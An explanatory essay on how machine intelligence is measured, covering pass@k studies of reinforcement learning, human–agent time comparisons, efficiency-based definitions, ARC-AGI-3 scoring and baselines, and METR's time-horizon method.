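Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made success more likely without adding new ways of reasoning. They found that a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school arithmetic problems, a base model solved 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of those at least one solution was sound. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by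 luck is very unlikely.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that the measure counts lucky guesses as successes. When they required both the answer and the reasoning to be correct, the trained version of a 32-billion-weight model beat the base version at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The objection is fair for mathematics, though another language model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks. Lucky guesses don't explain the programming results.

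A budget can also limit the length of each attempt. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, which already wrote out long reasoning. With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, 82 per cent of the change in scores came from whether the model finished in time. On the problems where training had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 0.44 and the trained models 0.68, but the starting models reached 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. On problems chosen the same way at 8,000 tokens, the starting models rose from 0.38 to 0.59, still below the trained models' 0.65. More computation could therefore replace most of what training had added under the tight limits, but not always all of it.

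In Yang's comparison, problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points, but the comparison used only eight attempts per problem, far fewer than Yue and colleagues used. Other studies have found similar results on small samples. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 arithmetic problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, from 0.667 to 0.633.

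Ordinary training might add so little because a common method scores each attempt against the average of its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Before each round of training, they had a stronger model write worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of the weaker model's ability. Pass@256 was then 9.8 points higher than the base models', while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions, so in both cases some of the new ability came from outside the model.

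But reinforcement learning can also produce new solutions without a teacher. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented programming puzzles with their own notation, so a model could not have seen solutions before. On one family of puzzles, the base model failed all 128 attempts. The researchers first rewarded programs for each test they passed, then only for passing every test. For about 450 training steps after that change, the model almost never succeeded. Then its score rose suddenly, and it eventually solved the whole family. The base model might still have succeeded once in a million attempts, but a model that goes from that to near certainty has, for practical purposes, gained an ability. The trained models still did badly on puzzles that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

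The result also depends on the task and on earlier training. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained to search for information over many steps did better with its best of two attempts than the base model did with its best of sixteen, but many of Yue and colleagues' base models needed more than sixteen attempts to catch up. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, when it started directly from a model that was still learning to predict text. When the model had first studied worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning mostly made it succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

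Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that nobody can tell whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without specifying what the base model could already do. If the base model sometimes solves a whole problem, training can make it succeed more often. If it has all the necessary skills but never combines them, training may fail until someone shows it a few combinations. If it lacks the skills, it has to learn them first. Qu tested this argument only on artificial tasks with three small models, but it accounts for most of the conflicting results.

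Miłosz and colleagues took a chess network that plays without search and trained it further by having it play itself. It learned to solve puzzles where it had previously ranked the winning move second or third, but none where it had assigned that move a probability below about 5 per cent.

"It only made success more likely" is therefore a fair description of much ordinary training, but it can understate the change. A surgeon whose operations succeed 90 per cent of the time is more capable than one who succeeds 5 per cent of the time, because a patient can't undergo a hundred attempts. For a mathematician with an automatic proof checker, the base model that eventually solves more problems may be the better choice. As with Sunehag's two chess engines, the ranking depends on the budget, here the number of attempts the user can make and check.

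### Equal hours for researchers and agents

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave people and machines the same working hours on professional tasks, unlike the chess and pass@k comparisons. The study, from the evaluation organisation METR, used seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics processor. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and AI agents, language models that could write and run code, worked on the same tasks.

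With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people, which gave them an early lead, but the experts improved more with additional time.

Wijk and colleagues got the experts' 32-hour result by combining several eight-hour attempts and counting the best one, rather than by having anyone work on a task for 32 hours. The agents' hours could also be split into many short runs. The 32-hour figure therefore resembles pass@k for both sides, and it doesn't show what one person would do with four working days. An eight-hour agent run cost about 123 dollars on average and an expert about 1,855 dollars, so matching the two sides by money instead of hours would have given the agents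 about fifteen times as much time.

"Only faster" fairly described the average result for the agents of 2024, because their lead disappeared as the time allowed increased. It did not fit every task, since one agent wrote graphics processor code that ran faster than any expert's.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal on a longer task, reproducing the results of recent machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI's model o1 led researchers with doctoral training in the first few hours, but they overtook it after about a day. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, against 26.6 per cent for o1.

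Both studies tested models from 2024. Later models can complete much longer tasks, so an agent's lead may now last well beyond two hours, or people may no longer overtake it within 32 hours. Only a new comparison with human experts over the same hours could show whether either has happened.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but a general method that can use more computation later overtakes it. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more computation without limit. He cites Deep Blue, whose victory dismayed researchers who had hoped to win with programs based on how people understand chess, and gives similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer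 vision.

If Sutton is right, nearly all capable systems will need a huge amount of computation, so that need can't by itself show that a system lacks ability. People depend on scale too. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's, and we don't think less of human reasoning because it might not be possible with a smaller brain.

Building knowledge of a subject into a machine can still help. Monroe and colleagues designed part of their network around the geometry of the chessboard, and it performed as well as a more general design while using about 60 per cent as much computation. But they tested only small networks, and Sutton could reply that the advantage may fade as networks grow.

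Dependence on scale does count against some claims about a system. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. It learned far less from each game than a human champion does, which is a good reason to deny that it learns as efficiently as a person, though it may still play better. Dependence on scale also limits who can use an ability. A hospital that can run only one attempt per patient gets little from a model that needs a thousand.

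## Can efficiency serve as the test?

AlphaZero plays chess better than a person, although it learns far less from each game. Several researchers have tried to account for both facts with one measure by defining intelligence as efficiency, or how much a system achieves with the resources it uses. Brute force then counts against a system because it wastes resources. But a system can use little of one resource and a lot of another, so the result depends on which resources the measure includes. The most developed test of this kind, ARC-AGI-3, counts moves in unfamiliar games. In September 2026, a machine needed fewer moves than people on nearly every level but cost much more per game.

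### What different measures charge for

One well-known measure counts no resources at all. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, from noughts and crosses to a whole world, and the total reward in each is at most 1. The agent's score is a sum over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate:

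score = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*μ*)

Here *V*(*μ*) is the agent's expected reward in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter don't specify how an agent chooses its actions, and they set no time limit for each one. Block's table of conversations and the clerk who takes 6,300 years over one word-piece therefore each score the same as any other agent that gives the same replies. This suits Legg and Hutter's aim of comparing agents that may be built in completely different ways, but it means the score doesn't show whether an agent used brute force.

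The mathematician Leonid Levin found a way to charge for both storage and time. The Levin complexity of an answer is the lowest total, among all programs that produce the answer, of

program length in bits + log<sub>2</sub>(number of steps).

The council with 100 proposals needs 100 yes-or-no answers, which is 100 bits. For a program that contains the answer, length in bits plus the logarithm of running time comes to about 100. The total is also about 100 for a very short program that tries all 2<sup>100</sup> sets, because of its running time. This fits the intuition that storing an answer and finding it by blind search are both brute force. The official's better method takes 100,000 steps, which adds only 17, but its instructions might take several hundred bits, so its total could be higher on a problem this small. With 1,000 proposals, the total for either kind of brute force is about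 1,000. Her method then takes a million steps, which adds 20 to the length of the same instructions.

Levin's formula penalizes slow programs only lightly, since doubling the running time adds just one bit to the total. A search that would outlast the universe can add no more than a dozen extra letters of program would. The formula also measures how hard an answer is to produce, rather than the intelligence of whoever produces it.

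In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed dividing the rarity of equally good outcomes, in bits, by the resources spent on finding one. If only one possible set of projects in a million is as good as the council's choice, the choice is worth about 20 bits, because a million is about 2<sup>20</sup>. An official who found it after examining 50 sets gets 0.4 bits per set, while a machine that found it by checking a million sets at random gets 0.00002. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because its ratio is so low, even though it has produced things no engineer can build.

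However, simple division can give a higher score to someone who does very little. A person who picks one set at random and stops averages 1.4 bits for that set, more than three times the official's figure. So the ratio is only useful for comparing systems that reach similar results or have similar budgets.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) concentrates on learning. Chollet argues that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can buy any level of skill at a given task, so the skill tells us little about the system's intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula is an average over many tasks of

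(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalising is difficult when the solution has little in common with what the system learned in training. By this definition, two students with the same mark are not equally intelligent if one needed ten lessons and the other a hundred. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) contrasts this definition with those based on performance. A system can know more than an educated adult and still do very badly by Chollet's standard if it can't solve puzzles unlike those it has met.

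Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes the definition but finds the mathematics behind it unconvincing. Chollet measures the difficulty of generalising as the length of the shortest program that turns what the system learned in training into a solution, divided by the length of the shortest program that solves the task from scratch. Both lengths depend on the programming language. If they are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every program needs another million bits, it is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest. No program can calculate these shortest lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed margin. Gurevich thinks the formula may still serve as inspiration, but anyone who wants a score needs a cruder measure.

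| Measure | What counts as success | What it charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward in many environments | Nothing |
| Levin | Producing a given answer | Program length and the logarithm of time |
| Yudkowsky | An outcome few alternatives could match | Whatever resources the user chooses |
| Chollet | Skill at unfamiliar tasks | Prior knowledge and experience |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Finishing the levels of a new game | Moves in the game |

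### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

In Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, test-takers saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. Each puzzle was different, to make memorising useless. But the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. Developers could later generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, believes that something like this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the puzzles as grids of numbers without saying which number stood for which colour. The model still matched numbers to colours correctly in its reasoning, which suggests that some of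 its skill came from training data.

The third version, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), makes the test taker learn by acting. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use no words or cultural symbols and rely on ideas people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

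The designers considered data, time, computation and risk as resources to count. They made what they call an "opinionated decision" to let a single number stand for all of them: the moves a player needs on first meeting a game. Reasoning between moves is free. For each level that a machine finishes,

level score = (human baseline ÷ machine's moves)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 115%.

The ARC Prize documentation gives examples for a baseline of 10 moves. A machine that also takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. The designers squared the ratio of baseline moves to machine moves because they wanted a heavier penalty for trial and error. Without squaring, 20 moves would score 50 per cent. A machine reaches the maximum score when it uses about 7 per cent fewer moves than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise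 the score.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. A machine that plays the first three levels exactly at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent, while one that finishes the game but takes twice as many moves as people on every level scores 25 per cent. A machine can therefore complete the whole game and still get a low score. To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, by which point finishing would earn at most 4 per cent for that level.

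The baseline changed soon after the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was at first the second-best of ten players, and the score on each level was capped at 100 per cent. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115 per cent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. First, at least one level forced players to make an early choice blindly, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest route. Second, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still ended up below 100 per cent.

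Suppose four people finish a level in 10, 12, 18 and 30 moves. The old baseline is 12. The new one is 18, because the foundation takes the slower of the middle two when the number of players is even. A machine that needs 18 moves would score 44 per cent under the old rule and 100 per cent under the new one. The foundation found that scores rose by only about half a percentage point overall, but the change can matter much more for a machine that plays about as well as people.

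### Who set the human baseline

The foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. It reports 458 participants in its account of the study and 486 in the paper. They received around 130 dollars, plus five dollars for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at a game, though they could restart the current level. Staff asked them to stop after 20 minutes and made them stop after 30.

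The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. It has published the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten players who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 12 solved sp80 and 2 of 14 solved bp35. Across all 25 games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

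The foundation revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people solved, so the 100 per cent follows from how it chose the games. If ten people try a game that only one person in five can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is still about 62 per cent. The 100 per cent figure resembles pass@10 for people, since someone in a small group will usually solve a game even though a particular person may well not.

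The baseline for a level also leaves out everyone who failed to finish it. In sp80, at least ten people finished the first level, three finished the fifth and two finished the sixth and last. The slower of those two people therefore sets the baseline for the last level, which carries 29 per cent of the game's weight. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half the players finished, so the median player, counting those who failed, did not solve the game.

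OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI benefits if the human figure is low, but its estimate is consistent with a completion rate of 42 per cent. Other designers do count the people who struggle. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a way of giving models visual input, uses a second collection of games whose human reference is the median score of everyone who played.

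Either reference can be reasonable. Comparison with successful players shows whether a machine that solves a game does so as economically as people who solve it, while comparison with all players shows whether it would do better than a typical person. A score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is based on the first comparison, so a machine could fall well short of it and still outscore most people.

### From half a per cent to 99.9

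At launch in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the paper. The first reports had put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead with 0.37 per cent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

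In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games it uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward written notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. The foundation tested both harnesses at several settings for how much the model reasons before it replies.

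| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

OpenAI had found a similar gap in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

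The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning is a poor basis for comparing it with them. The 99.9 per cent is the fairer figure for that comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet took a similar position after OpenAI's July results. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the 99.9 per cent depends on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. That is a good objection to using the figure to rank companies, but it matters less for a comparison with people.

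In the run at the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize's staff had expected that even a machine able to solve the games would need much more exploration than a person, and that this would still separate the two. The foundation says this remains true of brute-force programs, but it found that leading models generally play within the range of human efficiency once they have grasped a game's rules. Astra's notes suggest that it managed this by reducing each scene to a compact shorthand of objects, positions and rules, then listing in order the changes it had to make.

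Smaller systems still score far below Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden games of the foundation's public competition, where entrants have nine hours, a single graphics processor and no internet connection. The winner of the competition's first stage had scored 1.21. Both the model and the computing budget contribute to the gap with Astra, and nobody has measured their separate effects.

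Many of the higher scores come from the public games and deserve little weight. The foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on these games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100 per cent, at 2,986 dollars, for a system called Tycho. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a different model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, a second chance that the human players did not have. Banwait's table includes a self-reported 99.99 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is hard to reconcile with 38.3 for its successor under similar settings.

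### Cheaper in moves, dearer in dollars

Astra's best run cost 18,817 dollars for 55 games, or about 342 dollars each. The foundation puts the human cost at 12.78 dollars per game attempted, before the bonus. If people finished 42 per cent of their attempts, as they did on the public games, a solved game cost about 35 dollars including the bonus. The private games are harder, so the human cost per solved game was probably higher. On this rough estimate, Astra cost about ten times as much as a person per solved game and used half as many moves.

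The foundation also compares energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, worth 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A session covers nine games, so the energy for each costs less than a tenth of a cent. By this measure, Astra looks about half a million times as expensive.

The foundation considers the cost of electricity for a brain closer to the cost of running an AI, since most of the human fee pays for people's time and willingness to come. But Astra's price also covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps a profit, whereas the electricity for a brain leaves out everything needed to raise and educate a person. It would be fairer to compare the human fee with Astra's price, or the brain's energy use with Astra's, though the energy comparison requires knowing how much electricity Astra used.

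These figures show that the main problem with an efficiency test is choosing which resource to measure. On the same games and in the same runs, a person is more intelligent than Astra if the test counts dollars but less intelligent if it counts moves. Anyone who calls one of them more efficient has to explain why the resource they chose matters. An employer cares about money, while the number of moves matters where each trial is dangerous or irreversible, as it might be for a robot in a damaged building.

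### What fewer moves leave unexplained

A player who makes the same choices in a tenth of the time still uses the same number of moves. Astra used fewer moves than the people did in these games, so its result counts against the simplest version of "only faster", in which a machine wins by trying things at a rate no person could match.

But a machine can use its speed to make fewer moves if the test doesn't count computation. Banwait points out that the scoring rule favours doing as much calculation as possible before each move. A program could work out a game's rules, simulate a million ways to continue and then play only the best. The system that Zeng and colleagues built works similarly. It writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. If the planning consists of trying every possibility, the system is still using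 brute force, but in simulation, where ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count the moves.

The foundation saw some of this when it gave Astra a harness for running its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols. The foundation kept these results apart from the main ones because its human players had no such tools. In the official runs with the Provider Adapter, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning set to "none", so it doesn't seem to need long deliberation before each move. But that run cost more than the one at the maximum setting, so it probably didn't use less computation in total.

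The count also leaves out training. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and all relevant experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only experience within the game. A person or model that had played thousands of similar games would have an advantage that the score didn't show. Keeping most games private prevents developers from training on them directly, but not from training on similar ones.

Some evidence suggests that this has happened, though with a different model. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on a private set of puzzle games described in *Witness* (2026), which uses the same scoring rule as ARC-AGI-3 and takes members of its own team as the human reference. Opus 5 scored 43.4, and The Decoder reports that it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules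 of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, but his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and part of it could come from better general reasoning, which the foundation credits.

A count of moves can also reflect how a player sees the game. People looked at a picture, while models usually receive the grid as text. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game as 4,096 numbers, and it failed after 200 to 300 moves. With an image it needed 12 to 24, and when it could also write code it needed 6, against a human baseline of about 10. Banwait tried each setup only once. The ARC-AGI-3 paper maintains that the format does not hold models back, because Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on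 one game when researchers gave it a specially designed harness but kept the input format the same. That result shows that a model can overcome the format with help, but not that the format is harmless without help, so some of the poor scores at launch may have measured how well models perceived the grid more than how well they learned.

Even equal efficiency would not mean equal understanding. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a machine and a person may follow similar paths without forming the same ideas, and that there is no reason to define good reasoning as human-like efficiency. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result, which is seldom true outside a game.

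The human players may also have had little reason to save moves. They earned five dollars for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer moves. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. Under those conditions, it makes sense to press a key and see what happens rather than spend two minutes thinking about what it might do. Astra had no such time limit, so it may have needed fewer moves partly because it did more thinking before each one. The foundation could test this by recruiting new players, giving them a whole afternoon and a notepad for each game, and paying them for every move they saved.

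## What does it mean to measure a machine in hours of human work?

Counting moves works in a game, where everyone agrees on what a move is. For ordinary work, researchers often measure a task by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. On this scale, a machine that can complete five-hour tasks ranks above one that can complete only five-minute tasks, however fast either runs. The scale works well when people spend the hours working out what to do, but badly when they spend them repeating an easy step.

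### A machine against an expert with a time limit

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wanted to replace the single threshold of AGI with a scale. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task.

| Time for the expert | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising an object in a picture, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
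| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up a fact |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, giving a legal opinion |
| 1 day | Reviewing a scientific paper, negotiating a business deal |
| 1 month | Supervising a large project, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

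Ngo compares what a machine can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a fixed amount, because he expects that a machine that can do a task at all will nearly always do it cheaply. The machine's speed therefore doesn't affect whether it qualifies.

The time limit also doesn't count the years an expert spent learning. One commenter on Ngo's proposal pointed out that a chess grandmaster who looks at a board for one second could easily beat GPT-4, and that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory just as quickly. Both would be drawing on decades of work. Another commenter objected that a year does not cover everything people can do, since becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes longer.

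Ngo adds a second number to describe machines that outperform groups. A (*t*,*n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. Genewein and colleagues chose a standard with far fewer people and more time, tens of thousands of experts for ten years. Ngo's notation keeps the number of people separate from the time, which matters for tasks that are hard to divide.

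### Can many short shifts replace a long one?

Ngo's scale stops at a year because he thinks longer projects "can almost always be decomposed into subtasks" that people can solve without understanding the whole project. He mentions the proof of Fermat's last theorem as a project that took people much longer than a year. If he is right, and the same holds for shorter jobs, enough people with a little time each could replace one person with a lot of time.

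Researchers call the idea of dividing thought into small, separate pieces *factored cognition*. Ought, a non-profit, tested a version of it with programmers who worked in relay on mathematical programming problems. Each had about ten minutes, then left the code and some notes for the next person, who had not seen the problem before. The relays solved some of the problems, so a chain of people can make progress on a task that none of them has time to finish. Measuring how much the handovers reduced performance would require comparing the relays with single programmers who had the same total time.

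When people split a job into a relay, the extra labor depends on how long each newcomer takes to catch up. Suppose a job takes one programmer four hours. If nobody needed to catch up, 24 people could finish it in ten-minute turns. If each newcomer spends four minutes reading the notes, only six minutes remain for new work, and the relay needs 40 people. If the notes take all ten minutes to read, the job will never be finished, however many people take a turn.

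Turing's clerk could hand over to a successor with a short note because the rules fixed the next step, but in research, notes may not be enough. A commenter on Ngo's proposal described spending a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end, the commenter had developed concepts specific to the device and could say at once how a weaker laser would affect its performance, even if nobody had asked before. A colleague could read the measurements in an afternoon but would probably need weeks to rebuild the concepts.

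AI systems face the same problem when a long task involves more text than they can keep in context. GPT-5.6 Sol was much like a relay programmer with poor notes when it ran in the ARC-AGI-3 harness that discarded its earlier reasoning.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measurements in human hours come from METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a system's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. They estimated it in four steps.

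METR first timed people with relevant expertise. The current test has 228 software tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to jobs that take up to 30 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, about four software engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours, since 2 × 8 = 4 × 4. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate.

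Next, they ran each AI model on the same tasks with the same instructions, around eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A program marked each run as a success or a failure.

The third step is to fit a curve to the results. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, the curve is

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*).

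The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *α* reflects how capable the model is, and *β* reflects how steeply its success declines as *t* increases. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, every doubling of *t* cuts the odds by the same proportion, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

Finally, they find the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. They can do the same for other success rates, and METR usually also reports an 80 per cent horizon.

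On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These two numbers determine the curve. Between 27 and 289 minutes, task length doubles about 3.4 times and the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 down to even, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.67. A 16-hour task is another 1.7 doublings longer, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 2, so the model should succeed on about a third of such tasks.

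| Time the task takes people | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

So the model can succeed at tasks longer than its horizon and fail at shorter ones. On the same curve, the 99 per cent horizon would be about seven seconds. That extrapolation is too extreme to take literally, but the 50 per cent horizon is clearly of little use to someone who needs near-certainty.

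The choice of success rate also affects comparisons between models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, relayed METR's time horizons for GPT-5 on the older tasks as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's at 50 per cent but almost the same at 80 per cent, so it was hardly more reliable on half-hour jobs.

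### What the hours leave out

The five hours in a five-hour horizon are hours of human work, and METR does not use the machine's running time to calculate them. If the same model ran on chips ten times as fast and gave the same answers, its horizon would stay the same. A long horizon is therefore evidence of something other than speed, although a fast model may still benefit from testing more ideas before it submits an answer.

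A time horizon can't show that a machine can do more than people can. Every task has either a measured time, which means at least one person has completed it, or an expert's estimate of how long a person would take. The best possible result is that a model completes all of these tasks.

A five-hour horizon also falls well short of what Ngo means by a 5-hour AGI. His standard covers most cognitive tasks and requires the machine to beat most experts. METR's tasks come from software, and the model only has to pass half of the ones that take people five hours.

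An average success rate of 50 per cent can also mislead, because, as with pass@k, it need not mean an even chance on every task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 per cent of the time, a model's runs on a given task either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60 per cent if the runs were independent, with the success rates on METR's curve. So a model with a five-hour horizon tends to have some five-hour tasks it can do and others it can't, and trying again helps less than the 50 per cent suggests.

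### The newest values are the least certain

The first study estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values for several models, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives those for the two Claude Opus models. The last row comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new systems.

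| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

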